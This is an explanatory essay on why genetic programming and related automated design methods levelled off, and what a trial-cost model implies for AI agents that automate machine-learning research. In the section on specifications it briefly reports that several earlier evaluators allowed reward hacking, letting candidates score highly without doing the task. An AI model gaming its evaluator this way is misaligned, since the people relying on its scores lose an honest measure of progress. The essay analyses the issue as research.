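# Why automated design methods stalled, and what that implies for AI that automates AI research

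## Automated design as a search with three costs

Automated design means having a computer produce a program, circuit, algorithm or neural-network architecture that a person would otherwise have designed. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. *Genetic Programming* (McDermott and O'Reilly, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 that research on machine intelligence would have a lot to do with searches, and named biological evolution as one that had plainly worked. In 1950 he compared the structure of the machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

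Since then researchers have replaced Turing's experimenter with a scoring program and let the search run by itself. Several families of such systems produced real results and then levelled off. AI systems now do machine-learning research in a similar way, proposing experiments, running them and judging the results with little human help. Whether they will level off too depends a good deal on why the earlier systems did. Three explanations are worth testing: how the systems represented and varied designs, how their builders specified success, and the resources each trial required.

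### Propose, score, keep or discard

Nearly all of these systems run the same loop. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a small project called *autoresearch* (March 2026) that shows the loop in its simplest form. An AI system edits the single file of code that trains a small language model, then runs the training for five minutes. If the score improves, the system keeps the edit; otherwise, it restores the old code before trying another. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

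*Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026), which applies the loop to a program that picks out solar panels in images, gives the rule as a formula. The loop keeps a proposed edit Δ to the current program *x* only if *m*(*x* + Δ) > *m*(*x*), where *m* is the score after an hour of training. If the run crashes, the loop rejects the edit. Other systems apply the same logic to a population of candidates, picking the better ones as parents and replacing the rest with their offspring.

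The representation is the form in which a system writes its candidates, and variation is the step that makes new candidates from old ones. The representation determines what a small change can do. In the standard form of genetic programming, which evolves a population of programs, each program is a tree. The expression (*x* × *y*) − (*x* + 2), for example, has the minus sign at its root and a branch for each bracket. Mutation replaces a branch with a random new one, while crossover swaps branches between two trees. Another version writes the program as a list of whole numbers, three for each operation, so changing one number may change where an operation gets an input or turn an addition into a division. Two programs can be one small change apart in one representation and many changes apart in the other. In autoresearch, the representation is ordinary Python text and the variation is whatever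 edit the language model writes.

A specification states what is wanted, whether as a logical formula, a set of test cases or a score. The fitness function scores each candidate, and an evaluation is one trial of one candidate. Karpathy's fitness function is bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. When the real aim is to improve much larger models, bits per byte after five minutes of training is a proxy, a measurement that takes little compute and stands in for the desired result.

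A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, tuned to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. The text includes a great deal of program code and many research papers, so the model can write both. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it as text. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents run machine-learning experiments. An agent reads a record of earlier trials, with their scores, running times and crash reports. It then writes down a hypothesis, edits the training code to match and submits the edited code. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, runs the trial and adds the outcome to the record. The agents in *AgentDiscover*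 (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) have more freedom. They query a database of past attempts themselves, run side experiments before they submit anything, and choose which approach to pursue next, which earlier systems left to a fixed rule.

### What one improvement costs

Suppose a proposed change has probability *p* of being a true improvement, and each trial costs *c*, in money or hours of computing. If the trials are independent, the search needs an average of 1/*p* trials to find one improvement, at a total cost of about *c*/*p*.

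This is crude, but it is easy to fill in from real runs. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune's *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which is one in 35, or one every 2.4 hours. Ning and colleagues logged 45 improvements in 1,197 trials over three tasks, about one in 27. In one of the tasks, Parameter Golf, agents look for the best small language model that fits into 16 megabytes, and each trial is allowed ten minutes on eight H100s, a type of data-centre processor. They found 36 improvements in 900 trials on this task, or one in 25. Each trial uses up to 80 processor-minutes, so an improvement takes up to about 33 processor-hours.

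Improvements vary in size, which the formula ignores. The 36 improvements on Parameter Golf lowered the score by only 0.81%, while five improvements on another of the tasks, a fixed-budget training run called NanoChat-D12, raised its benchmark score by 38.7%. *p* also fell during the search. Of the 36 improvements, 16 came in the first 200 trials and 20 in the next 700, so the rate dropped from 8% to under 3%. Progress per trial fell even more, to roughly a thirtieth of its earlier level, as the first 200 trials took the score from 1.0810 to 1.0731 and the remaining 700 took it only to 1.0722. Some of this decline is expected when the easier improvements are found first.

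Running trials in parallel brings improvements sooner, but it doesn't lower the price of each trial. On Parameter Golf, ten specialist agents ran 18.15 trials an hour, against 2.26 for a single agent. That is about eight times as many rather than ten because the agents shared processors and a queue.

### Credit for part of the answer

So far, each improvement has raised the score by itself. But many of the results people want from a search need several changes together, and whether the search finds them depends almost entirely on whether the score rewards partial solutions.

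Suppose a goal needs four changes, and a proposal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting each one. If the score rises with every change, the search can find and keep them one at a time, which takes four searches of about 1,000 trials, or 4,000 in all. If the score rises only when all four are present, a single candidate has to contain them all. If the changes are independent, the probability of that is (1/1,000)⁴, so the search takes about 10¹² trials. At five minutes a trial on one machine, the first search takes about two weeks and the second about nine and a half million years. A fifth change would add 1,000 trials to the first search and multiply the second by 1,000, so making computers a thousand times cheaper would let the second search handle only one more change on the same budget.

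In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon illustrates the point with a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can only try whole combinations should expect to need fifty billion billion tries. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and should need only about 500.

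Real programs are more complicated than dials, but *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment on them. Populations of small computer programs copied themselves with random errors and competed for processor time, and a program earned extra time by performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they agree. The shortest program for it that the experimenters could write by hand took 19 instructions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded, even though the latter populations tested more distinct programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

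The same experiment also shows where the dial picture is too simple. Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, in 36 different ways, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. So a search does not need credit for every step, or for any particular step, as long as enough steps are rewarded. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU with every reward in place, the first program to perform it depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. A rule that keeps only improvements would have discarded that mutation. The *c*/*p* model doesn't cover such cases, so it is only a rough guide to the effort a search takes.

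### Where the price comes from

Each of the three explanations for past trouble attaches to a different part of the model.

Representation and variation set *p*. If most small changes to a program break it, *p* is tiny however good the scoring is. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, raised this concern in 1963. According to McDermott and O'Reilly, the issues he identified included the density of good programs in the search space, representation, and the behaviour of the operators that make new candidates. The proposer's knowledge matters as much. Simon distinguished two sources of selectivity in problem solving: feedback from the paths already tried and experience with similar problems. Random mutation uses only the first, through whatever survives. A language model also uses the second, from its training, and can make fuller use of the first if it can read the results. Ning and colleagues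 tested the effect of reading the results on Parameter Golf, where their agents found 16 improvements in 200 trials with the record of earlier trials in view and three without it. These are single runs, so the exact ratio means little, but the change in *p* is large, and the processors, task and score were held fixed.

Whether a scored improvement is real depends on the specification. Suppose the loop accepts one change in 25 and only half of the accepted changes do what their author wanted. Then a real improvement takes 50 trials on average, and if none of the accepted changes do, no number of trials is enough. The search's own scores don't reveal this problem. Some of the gap between scores and real improvement comes from exploits. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work allowed reward hacking, meaning that a candidate could get a high score without doing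 the task, and had to correct them. The rest comes from gains on a proxy that don't carry over to the real target. Karpathy checked for this on a modest scale. According to Kahn, the 20 changes together cut the training time of a larger but still fairly small model, a speed-up that Karpathy put at 11%.

Finally, compute limits how many trials a search can run. The solar-panel project gave each trial an hour and capped each search at 24 experiments, including the starting point. At the overall success rate of Ning and colleagues, a search of that length would produce about one improvement on average. They use the term "affordable iteration" for the requirement that results come back quickly enough to shape later proposals in the same search. All three of their tasks meet this requirement because their compute-intensive phases are short or capped, but many research questions do not.

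Improving one of these quantities can worsen another, so it is hard to attribute a disappointing search to any single one. A smaller test model lowers *c* but may also lower the share of improvements that are real. A stronger language model should raise *p* but makes each proposal more expensive. A score that gives credit for partial progress makes large goals more feasible, but it may also reward progress towards something else.

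### What counts as a stall

A method stalls when it still solves problems of a certain size but cannot solve harder ones within a reasonable budget. In the model, *c*/*p* rises with difficulty faster than budgets grow. Stalling differs from failure, where a method never produces anything useful. It also differs from flattening within a single run, such as the one on Parameter Golf, which may only mean that little is left to find on that task. Showing a stall requires comparing results across tasks of increasing difficulty.

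Genetic programming is the standard example. An article in The Conversation, *Evolutionary computation has been promising self-programming machines for 60 years*, credits it with significant research advances but asks where the machines are. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, observed that nobody evolves nontrivial software from scratch without human help. He attributed this to computational complexity, a strong form of the compute explanation. Other researchers favor the other two explanations, and a low *p* and a high cost can be hard to tell apart from outside.

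In the other families, the difficulty falls on different parts of the search. Discovery programs such as Eurisko used rules of thumb to propose new concepts and judge how interesting they were. Program synthesis constructs a program from a logical specification or from examples of its behaviour, and often accepts only a fully correct one, so partly correct programs get little credit. Neural architecture search looks for the structure of a neural network and has to train networks to score them. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep the evolutionary loop but have a language model write the candidates. Research automation, the newest family, has an agent carry out the whole cycle of machine-learning experiments.

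Karpathy and his critics disagree about how much of that last step is new, and both could be right. Kahn reports that critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning of models and training set-ups that large companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, as it existed then, was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch has a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and can use the internet. Those are good reasons to expect a higher *p*. But Karpathy also said the method suits problems with a metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate or has a more efficient proxy. That condition is about *c* and specification, and the older methods needed it too.

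Whether these limits also apply to AI that automates research depends on whether they came from the old methods or from the task itself. Limits caused by blind mutation should disappear once the proposals are no longer blind. Better proposals won't remove the limit if checking a worthwhile result takes months of computing, or if nobody can write down a score for it.

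## How far evolved programs got

Genetic programming became its own field largely through John Koza, who returned to research in 1987 and began evolving computer programs. Langdon (2023) reports in *Jaws 30* that within five years Koza's team had published solutions to 81 standard problems in artificial intelligence and machine learning. Researchers had usually built a separate technique for each problem, but Koza treated them all as searches for a program and used one method throughout. His 1992 book collecting the results was 834 pages long, partly because he expected readers to doubt that random changes could produce a working program.

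### Human-competitive results

Koza later set a harder standard than textbook problems. A result counts as "human-competitive" if it meets any of eight criteria. These include matching or improving on a patented invention, equaling a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new, beating the latest human solution to a long-standing problem, and performing competitively in a contest against people or programs written by people. None of the criteria concerns how large the evolved design is or how much work people did to set up the search.

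By 2008 Koza had counted 28 cases in which genetic programming had reproduced a patented invention, infringed a patent or produced something patentable. In 2004 he founded the Humies, annual prizes for human-competitive results from any kind of evolutionary search. Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014) reviewed the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 in *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners*. Of these, 22 used genetic programming and 15 used genetic algorithms, which typically evolve a list of values rather than a program. They classed 20 of the winning entries as design problems, such as circuits, lenses and game strategies, eight as optimization problems and only four as programming problems.

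One of the 2004 winners was an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission that launched three small satellites in 2006 to study the Earth's magnetic field. A team led by Jason Lohn at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved it with what Kannappan and colleagues class as developmental genetic programming. In this method, the evolved program is a set of instructions for building something, and the fitness function scores the result. Here the instructions extended a wire by some length or turned it by some angle. A simulator calculated how the resulting shape would radiate, and the fitness function measured how far that fell short of what the mission needed. The final antenna looks like a bent paperclip. NASA later changed the planned orbit, which changed the required radiation pattern. The team altered mainly the fitness function, ran the search again and had new antennas designed and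 built within about a month.

Automated antenna design worked as its proponents had hoped, under favorable conditions. A few kinds of instruction were enough to describe a useful antenna. The simulator could also score mediocre antennas, so the search was rewarded for partial progress.

A winner from pure mathematics had similar advantages. Spector and colleagues used genetic programming to search for expressions that represent particular functions in small algebraic systems, and a computer can check exactly whether an expression is correct. According to Kannappan and colleagues, it beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude, either in the time it took or in the size of the expressions it found.

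It is less clear how much credit the machine deserves. Koza had argued that genetic programming returns a lot of artificial intelligence for the little human intelligence that people put in. Kannappan and colleagues noticed that many winners had built a good deal of expert knowledge into the search, and concluded that a high ratio of artificial to human intelligence is a poor guide to promising problems. They preferred to ask what the machine adds to what people already know, even if that is only a chip with 1–2% more transistors. That is a sensible way to judge a tool, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that computers can program themselves. Two of the seven authors, Spector and Sipper, also had a stake in the prizes, having won eight Humies between them.

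### Success at something else

The four prizes for programming went to work that was far from general software. One winner evolved programs for quantum computers, and another evolved assembly programs, which are written in a processor's low-level instructions. The other two repaired faults in existing software. The repair work by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues relied on the working parts of the program, so people had done most of the programming before evolution started. The count of four depends on how the categories are drawn, since an evolved game strategy is also a program of sorts but is listed under design.

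Automatic programming, as the field first defined it, means producing a program from a high-level statement of what it should do. Some of the field's researchers came to think that most of its success had come from other problems. In *The Elephant in the Room*, O'Neill and Fagan (2018) describe research that set out to tackle automatic programming and "got distracted by success" in cellular networks, finance, engineering and other applications. They urged the field to return to the original problem and use whatever methods solved it, evolutionary or not.

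Kendall (2018), in *Is Evolutionary Computation evolving fast enough?*, made a different complaint, that few people outside universities used the methods. Evolutionary computation was over 60 years old, yet 3D printing, then about 35 years old, had spread much further. Kendall focused on two proposed approaches to automated software development, one of them genetic programming, and suggested that separate lines of research had to be combined in one framework before the methods could be used more widely.

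Neither complaint shows that there is a technical limit. Researchers may leave a problem because another is more rewarding, and a method can work well but still be awkward to use. Finding a limit requires a set of increasingly hard programming tasks that many people attempt.

### Beginners' exercises

For a long time, the field tested program synthesis either on toy problems, such as steering an artificial ant along a trail, or on tasks from a narrow domain with a small set of specialised instructions. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) introduced PSB1, a set of 29 exercises for people learning to program. The exercises require several types of data, loops and conditions, and programs too large to find by brute force. Helmuth's doctoral thesis (2015) gave the long-term aim as synthesizing large pieces of software, and presented introductory exercises as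 a step towards it.

By 2021 researchers had solved 26 of the 29 problems in the first suite with one genetic programming system or another. In *PSB2*, Helmuth and Kelly (2021) then published 25 harder problems, drawn from sources such as coding competitions and college courses, and expected them to keep researchers busy for six years or more. They left out any problem that a standard system had solved in over 60% of its first runs. Lower scores on PSB2 therefore partly reflect how they chose the problems, so the drop between suites can't be used to measure how quickly genetic programming fails as problems get harder.

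Language models trained to write code were becoming available to programmers around this time. In *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, on both suites. They gave it each problem's description in English and checked up to ten alternatives if its first suggestion failed. For genetic programming, they collected the published results and counted a problem as solved if any run in any paper had solved it. The totals were nearly equal, as the table below shows.

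Four years later, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) ran a closer comparison on PSB2 in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*. They ran PushGP, a system that evolves programs in a language built for the purpose, 100 times on each problem. They also queried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 times on each problem with each of three types of prompt. A program had to pass every training example and 2,000 further tests.

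| System | Information it received | PSB1 (29 problems) | PSB2 (25 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming, pooled results to 2021 | Examples | 26 | 17 |
| Copilot, 2021 | Description | 24 | 15 |
| Copilot, later test | Description | – | 20 |
| PushGP, 2025 | 200 examples | – | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 200 examples | – | 15 |
| GPT-4o | Description | – | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Both | – | 18 |

These totals overstate how reliably genetic programming works, because a problem counts as solved whether one run in 100 succeeds or all 100 do. Of its 17 problems, PushGP solved only five in more than half of its runs, and it solved four in exactly one run. Each full run evolves 1,000 programs for 1,200 generations, so a problem solved in one run out of 100 takes about 120 million candidate programs per solution.

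Small differences between problems also changed the results greatly. One problem in PSB2 is to return the middle character of a string, or the middle two if the length is even. PushGP succeeded in 75 runs. Another is to reverse every word of five or more letters in a sentence. A Python programmer can do this in a line or two, but PushGP failed in all 100 runs. GPT-4o, given only the descriptions, solved both problems in all 100 attempts.

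In defence of genetic programming, the description often spells out what the program should do step by step, while an evolutionary system has to infer this from examples. When Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the same examples, PushGP solved two more problems than GPT-4o did. PushGP also solved five problems that GPT-4o missed with every type of prompt, although the difference was statistically significant on only one of them, Snow Day. Together the two systems solved 23 of the 25 problems.

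Some of the answers may also have been in the language model's training data. When Sobania and colleagues typed the first five words of a coin-counting problem, Copilot supplied the rest of the description and a related function. But Copilot didn't only repeat memorized code. When they changed the arithmetic in another problem, its code matched every change.

Even where the scores were level, Copilot answered in seconds, while an evolutionary system could take days and had to start again for each new problem. The evolutionary system also needed a large set of examples, and Sobania and colleagues pointed out that for a small problem, writing the function by hand is quicker than writing 100 examples of what it should do. Hernandez and colleagues found that cutting the examples from 200 to 50 reduced PushGP's total from 17 to 14, but left GPT-4o's total unchanged whenever it had the description.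 The evolved code was also often bloated and hard to read.

These tasks are no longer difficult for language models. GPT-4o wrote each program in one attempt, without running it, and today's agents test and correct their code while writing it. Researchers have moved on to far larger tasks. *SpecFirst* (2026) uses ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents must rebuild 200 real programs, including the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The agents get the documentation and a copy of the program that they can run but not read, and hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, check the result. Researchers would not have set these tasks for an evolutionary system that struggled to reverse words, though the choice of tasks doesn't show how many of them agents complete.

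### Stalled or unfashionable

Another reading of this record is that genetic programming kept improving, but prejudice against random search or a lack of convenient tools kept people from using it. The prejudice was real. Langdon recalls that the idea of evolving a program seemed ludicrous before Koza's work, and that people thought it equally impossible for a computer to fix bugs until Forrest and colleagues did it with genetic programming. By 2010 the field's theory and applications had been expanding for two decades. Researchers also improved the method's benchmark results. Lexicase selection, which picks parents by their results on individual examples rather than by a total score, solved 13 of the PSB2 problems. A version that uses only some of the examples in each generation, and so can run for more generations, solved 17.

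Much of the evidence on both sides can't settle whether the method has stopped improving. Weak commercial uptake could mean that it has, but could equally mean that the method is inconvenient to use. A steady supply of Humies winners doesn't show continued progress either, because the judges award prizes every year whether or not the problems are getting harder, and failed attempts aren't entered.

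The benchmark results are better evidence, because fashion has little effect on them. The people who ran these systems believed in the method, had the tools and could choose settings that suited it. They made progress, but within a narrow range of difficulty. Six years after the first suite of beginners' exercises, the new challenge was a suite of somewhat harder ones, and on many of those only a few runs in a hundred succeeded. If the method were held back only by its reputation, its own specialists should have done better. Progress on writing general programs seems to have stalled, at least at the budgets they used, but nothing here points to a stall for antennas and other compact designs with a good simulator.

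The best remaining argument for genetic programming is that it had a much smaller computing budget than the language model. Hernandez and colleagues note that training a language model takes an enormous amount of computing, and cite an estimate that training GPT-3, the model from which Copilot descends, cost $4.3 million. They argue that a fair test would let genetic programming evaluate enough candidates to match that, but leave the test for future work. More computing would surely make genetic programming reliable on some of the problems it solved one time in a hundred. Whether it would also make large programs feasible depends on how quickly the odds of success fall as programs grow.

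## Why random changes to programs stopped paying

How quickly the odds fall depends on what a random change does to a program. Researchers ran into this problem about thirty years before Koza began evolving programs.

### Worse than guessing

In 1958 Friedberg described an experiment in getting a machine to learn to program itself. He simulated a very simple computer, Herman, on an IBM 704. Herman's programs had 64 instructions. The tasks were tiny, such as storing a 1 if two bits in memory were both 1. For each of the 64 places in a program, a learning procedure favored the instruction that had appeared there most often in successful programs. The procedure solved some very simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times as long as drawing whole programs at random would have taken.

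The small steps were part of the problem. A random draw gives a completely new program each time, but Herman's learner changed one instruction at a time, so most of the programs it tried were nearly identical to one that had just failed, and they usually failed too. The only feedback was success or failure, which didn't show whether a change had brought the program closer to working.

The deeper problem is that Herman's learner scored instructions one by one, but a single instruction has hardly any value by itself. Copying location 5 to the output is right if an earlier instruction has put the answer in location 5, and useless otherwise. An instruction's success record therefore mostly reflects which other instructions happened to be in the program, so credit should go to groups of instructions that do a job together.

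Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, made a series of changes and gave the machine some useful instructions to start with. It still did slightly worse than chance. They were encouraged that machines that graded individual instructions did better than machines that didn't. But the changes may only have made the search more random, which would bring any worse-than-random method closer to chance. Dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty clearly helped, and this didn't rely on the grading.

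### One step away from a small program

Genetic programming searches with larger units, since it can move a whole branch of a tree at once. We can count the effects of single changes in a small case.

Suppose the target is *x*² + *x* + 1 and the search has reached the candidate (*x* × *x*) + (*x* − 1). The score is the total error over the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The candidate is too low by 2 on each input, so its error is 10. Its tree has three operations and four leaves. If the operations can be +, − or × and the leaves can be *x*, 1 or 2, each of the seven nodes has two alternatives, which makes 14 possible one-node mutations.

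Two of the 14 mutations reduce the error. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the target exactly, and changing it to a multiplication sign halves the error. Replacing the *x* in *x* − 1 with a 2 changes the answers but leaves the total error at 10. The other 11 increase it.

If the second parent in a crossover is (*x* + 1) × 2, any of its five branches can replace any of the seven in the first parent, which makes 35 possible swaps.

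| Effect on the score | One-node mutations | Subtree swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 2 | 6 |
| No change | 1 | 7 |
| Worse | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 14 | 35 |

These odds are much better than in a normal search, because the target is one step away and the second parent contains the missing piece, *x* + 1. Even so, most changes make the program worse, and four of the seven swaps that don't affect the score only replace a leaf with an identical one.

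None of the changes makes the program crash, because the three operations accept any numbers. Koza required everything in his trees to have this property, called closure. Langdon explains that functions that would fail on some inputs were replaced with protected versions, such as a logarithm that returns a defined value when its input is zero or negative. So a random change usually produces a program that still runs but computes something else.

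A representation has good locality if small changes to the code cause small changes in its behaviour. Trees have good locality only in some places. For *x* = 4, the candidate gives 19. Changing the 1 to a 2 lowers this to 18, but changing the first plus sign to a multiplication sign raises it to 48, even though each change affects only one node. Without locality, the children of a good program are hardly better than random programs, so finding a good program does little to help the search.

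### The Royal Road

Crossover seemed to offer a way around the credit problem. John Holland, who supervised Koza's doctorate and brought crossover into the field, proposed what became the building-block hypothesis. It holds that a genetic algorithm finds short pieces that raise the score, spreads them through the population and combines them into larger pieces that raise it further. Credit would then go to groups without anyone having to identify them.

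Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, tested genetic algorithms on a problem built to suit them, the "Royal Road". A candidate is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all 1s adds 8 points to the candidate's score, and an incomplete block adds nothing. This makes the building blocks obvious, separate and easy to combine.

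They ran a genetic algorithm with crossover and three simple hill-climbers 200 times each. The genetic algorithm took 61,334 evaluations on average to find the perfect string. Two of the hill-climbers never found it within 256,000. The third, random-mutation hill-climbing, took only 6,179. It flips one random bit at a time and keeps the new string if the score is at least as good. Mitchell and Forrest point out in *Fitness Landscapes* that it differs from the other two because it accepts ties. A block with seven 1s scores no more than a block with two, so a climber that accepts only improvements gets stuck, while one that accepts ties can keep changing bits until it completes the block.

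The hill-climber's result is close to what theory predicts. It needs about 301 evaluations to complete a block of eight if there is only one block. As it completes more blocks, a growing share of its flips land inside finished ones and are wasted, so the expected total is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 6,549.

The genetic algorithm was slow largely because of hitchhiking. When a string completes a block, its score jumps and its copies spread quickly. The 0s elsewhere in the string spread with them, and the population loses the 1s it would need to complete the other blocks. Mitchell and colleagues also analyzed an idealized genetic algorithm without this problem. It draws strings at random and splices each new block it finds into one saved string. By their formula, it should need only about 700 evaluations, about a ninth as many as the hill-climber. But it must be given the blocks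 in advance, and a designer who could supply them would not need to search.

As the hypothesis predicts, crossover can combine good parts, but it needs a population that stays varied and rewards that suit it. A later version of the problem, with 128 bits, used smaller rewards, which kept one lucky string from taking over so fast. On that version, the genetic algorithm was much faster than the hill-climber at joining two and then four neighbouring blocks, and it reached four about twice as often. Neither joined eight within a million evaluations. *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing* (Prügel-Bennett, 2004) describes another toy problem, a slope interrupted by hurdles, on which a genetic algorithm with crossover easily beat the hill-climbers.

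Assembling good parts is harder in programs than in bit strings. On the Royal Road, a block does the same job in any string because crossover leaves it in the same position, but a branch of a program can land anywhere. In the small example, *x* + 1 improves the score in four of the seven places where it can land and worsens it in the other three. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) reviews experiments that tracked patterns in evolving programs. They found that crossover often broke patterns up early in a run, though one form of crossover, which restricts where the cuts can fall, became much less disruptive later. But a population can also become stable because its programs have become alike, rather than because evolution has assembled good parts. In Langdon's *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), evolution ran for up to 100,000 generations and did not appear to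 produce building blocks.

### Growing without getting better

Those long runs reliably produce larger programs without a matching gain in performance. This tendency is called bloat, and Koza saw it from the start.

The small example suggests one reason. We can add (*x* − *x*) × *S* to the candidate, where *S* is any branch of 89 nodes, without changing the output, because *x* − *x* is always zero. The enlarged program has 101 nodes and 202 possible one-node mutations, of which 178 fall inside *S* and have no effect. At most 21 of the 202, or about 10%, can be harmful, compared with 11 of 14 before. The padded program has the same score as the original, but its children are much more likely to keep that score, so padding tends to spread. Padding also makes improvements harder to find. The chance that a random mutation produces one of the two known improvements falls from one in seven to about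 one in 100.

Most researchers deal with bloat by limiting the size or depth of programs. This saves computing time, but Langdon warns that the limits carry risks. Long runs without such limits show what happens to evolution as programs get large.

### Changes that never reach the output

In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) measured how often a disturbance inside a large evolved program affects its answers. The task was to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. With a population of 50,000 program trees, about 47% of runs find a correct program by generation 50. Langdon let ten runs continue for 1,000 generations and took one tree from each. These trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes, and five were fully correct.

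He then went through every node of every tree, replaced the value computed there with a random number and checked whether the tree's final answer changed. Over all nodes and all 20 test cases, the answer stayed the same in 99.7% of 9,743,720 trials. Adding 1 to the value had nearly the same effect as replacing it.

This happens because most operations lose information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so replacing one with the other changes nothing higher in the tree. In these trees, most disturbances disappeared at a function that looks up an earlier answer and returns a default value if the lookup is invalid. Replacing one invalid lookup with another gave the same default. Other disturbances disappeared at a multiplication by zero, as in the padded example. These mechanisms are specific to the Fibonacci task, but Langdon argues that the loss of information is general. For instance, rounding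 has much the same effect in programs that use decimal numbers.

Each level of nesting stopped between 18% and 28% of the disturbances that reached it. At that rate, between 0.1% and 2% survive 20 levels, and the ten trees were 33 to 663 levels deep. In the smallest tree, a disturbance at 58 of the nodes (7.5%) changed at least one answer. In a tree 69 times as large, with 53,305 nodes, this was true of only 17 nodes (0.032%), so evolution had fewer places where a change could affect any answer.

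Disturbing a node's value is a fair approximation of editing the code that computes it. If replacing the value with a random number changes no answer, editing the code will rarely change one either. Most nodes of a tree are far from its root, so most random mutations and crossovers happen where they matter least. Beyond five to seven levels of nesting, most single changes no longer affect the fitness score.

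Langdon's longest runs show the same thing on a far larger scale. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) evolved programs for up to a million generations, and the largest had almost 400 million instructions. *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2022) reports programs of more than two billion instructions, nested 20,000 levels deep. The task was to match a sextic polynomial, a formula whose highest power is *x*⁶, which a person can write on one line. Improvements kept appearing, but the depth of the programs limited them. In 2024 Langdon generalized that the rate of improvement falls as the program trees grow and become more robust to crossover.

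The chance that a random change improves a program falls without reaching zero. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved programs written as lists of instructions instead of trees. The programs reached four million instructions over 100,000 generations. The long, fit programs typically withstood both crossover and mutation, but the runs typically found hundreds of improvements even in their later stages. Progress stalled in the sense that each improvement took more attempts to find, though improvements continued.

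These results also show that software can survive many random changes, contrary to the popular explanation that evolution fails because software is fragile. Tests on ordinary C and C++ programs found the same for human-written code. Nearly every change to the seven-node tree altered its output, and most did damage, while nearly every change to the large trees had no effect. Few changes helped in either case, so *p* in the cost model is small for both. Programmers can work on deeply nested code because they can test an inner function directly and know what it should return, but the fitness function in these runs scored only the final answer.

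### Four remedies

Researchers understood much of this early and tried to fix it by changing the representation or the way it varied.

With **automatically defined functions**, subroutines evolve along with the main program. If a program needs the same ten-node calculation in six places, the calculation has to evolve six times in an ordinary tree, but only once in a subroutine that the program calls six times. Koza later added operations that create and copy subroutines during the run, so that the way the program is divided could evolve too. Subroutines do help with problems that have repeated parts. But a subroutine is useless until something calls it correctly, and once six places depend on it, any change to it affects all six, which is Friedberg's credit problem again with larger pieces. Others tried libraries of reusable branches and programs made of several trees, but in Langdon's judgment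 these schemes "seem not to have taken hold". Few researchers have followed up Koza's early work on loops and recursion either.

**Grammars and types** rule out programs that make no sense, such as one that adds a length to a weight. This shrinks the search space, sometimes enormously, but legal programs aren't necessarily useful. All 14 mutations in the small example were legal, and 11 of them made the program worse.

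One method of this kind, grammatical evolution, makes locality worse. It represents each candidate program as a list of numbers from 0 to 255, and each number selects the next option in the grammar. With three options, 7 and 1 select the same one, because both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. If a mutation near the start selects a different option, the later numbers may apply to different choices, and the rest of the program can change completely. Some researchers found this mapping sloppy, but its flexibility made the method widely used, and Langdon counts well over 700 publications on it.

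**Semantic operators** are designed to improve locality by controlling how a change affects the program's answers. The simplest semantic crossover takes two parents that return numbers, *A* and *B*, and makes the child *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*, with *w* between 0 and 1. Every answer the child gives lies between its parents' answers, so its total error can't exceed that of the worse parent. This avoids most of the damage that ordinary crossover does. But the child contains both parents in full, and if programs double in size each generation, they are about a billion times larger after 30. Simplifying or sharing code limits this growth, but the result is still a blend of many programs rather than a short one that anybody could build on. Blending also makes sense only when the outputs are something like numbers, since two programs that each reverse the wrong words in a sentence, for example, have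 no useful average.

**Indirect encodings** evolve a recipe for a design instead of the design itself, as in NASA's evolved antenna. A short recipe can describe a large structure with many repeated parts, and one change to the recipe can alter all of those parts consistently. This suits antennas and other regular shapes. It helps less with a program whose parts all do different things, because the recipe has to be nearly as long as the program. A small change to the recipe can also alter much of the result, which again reduces locality.

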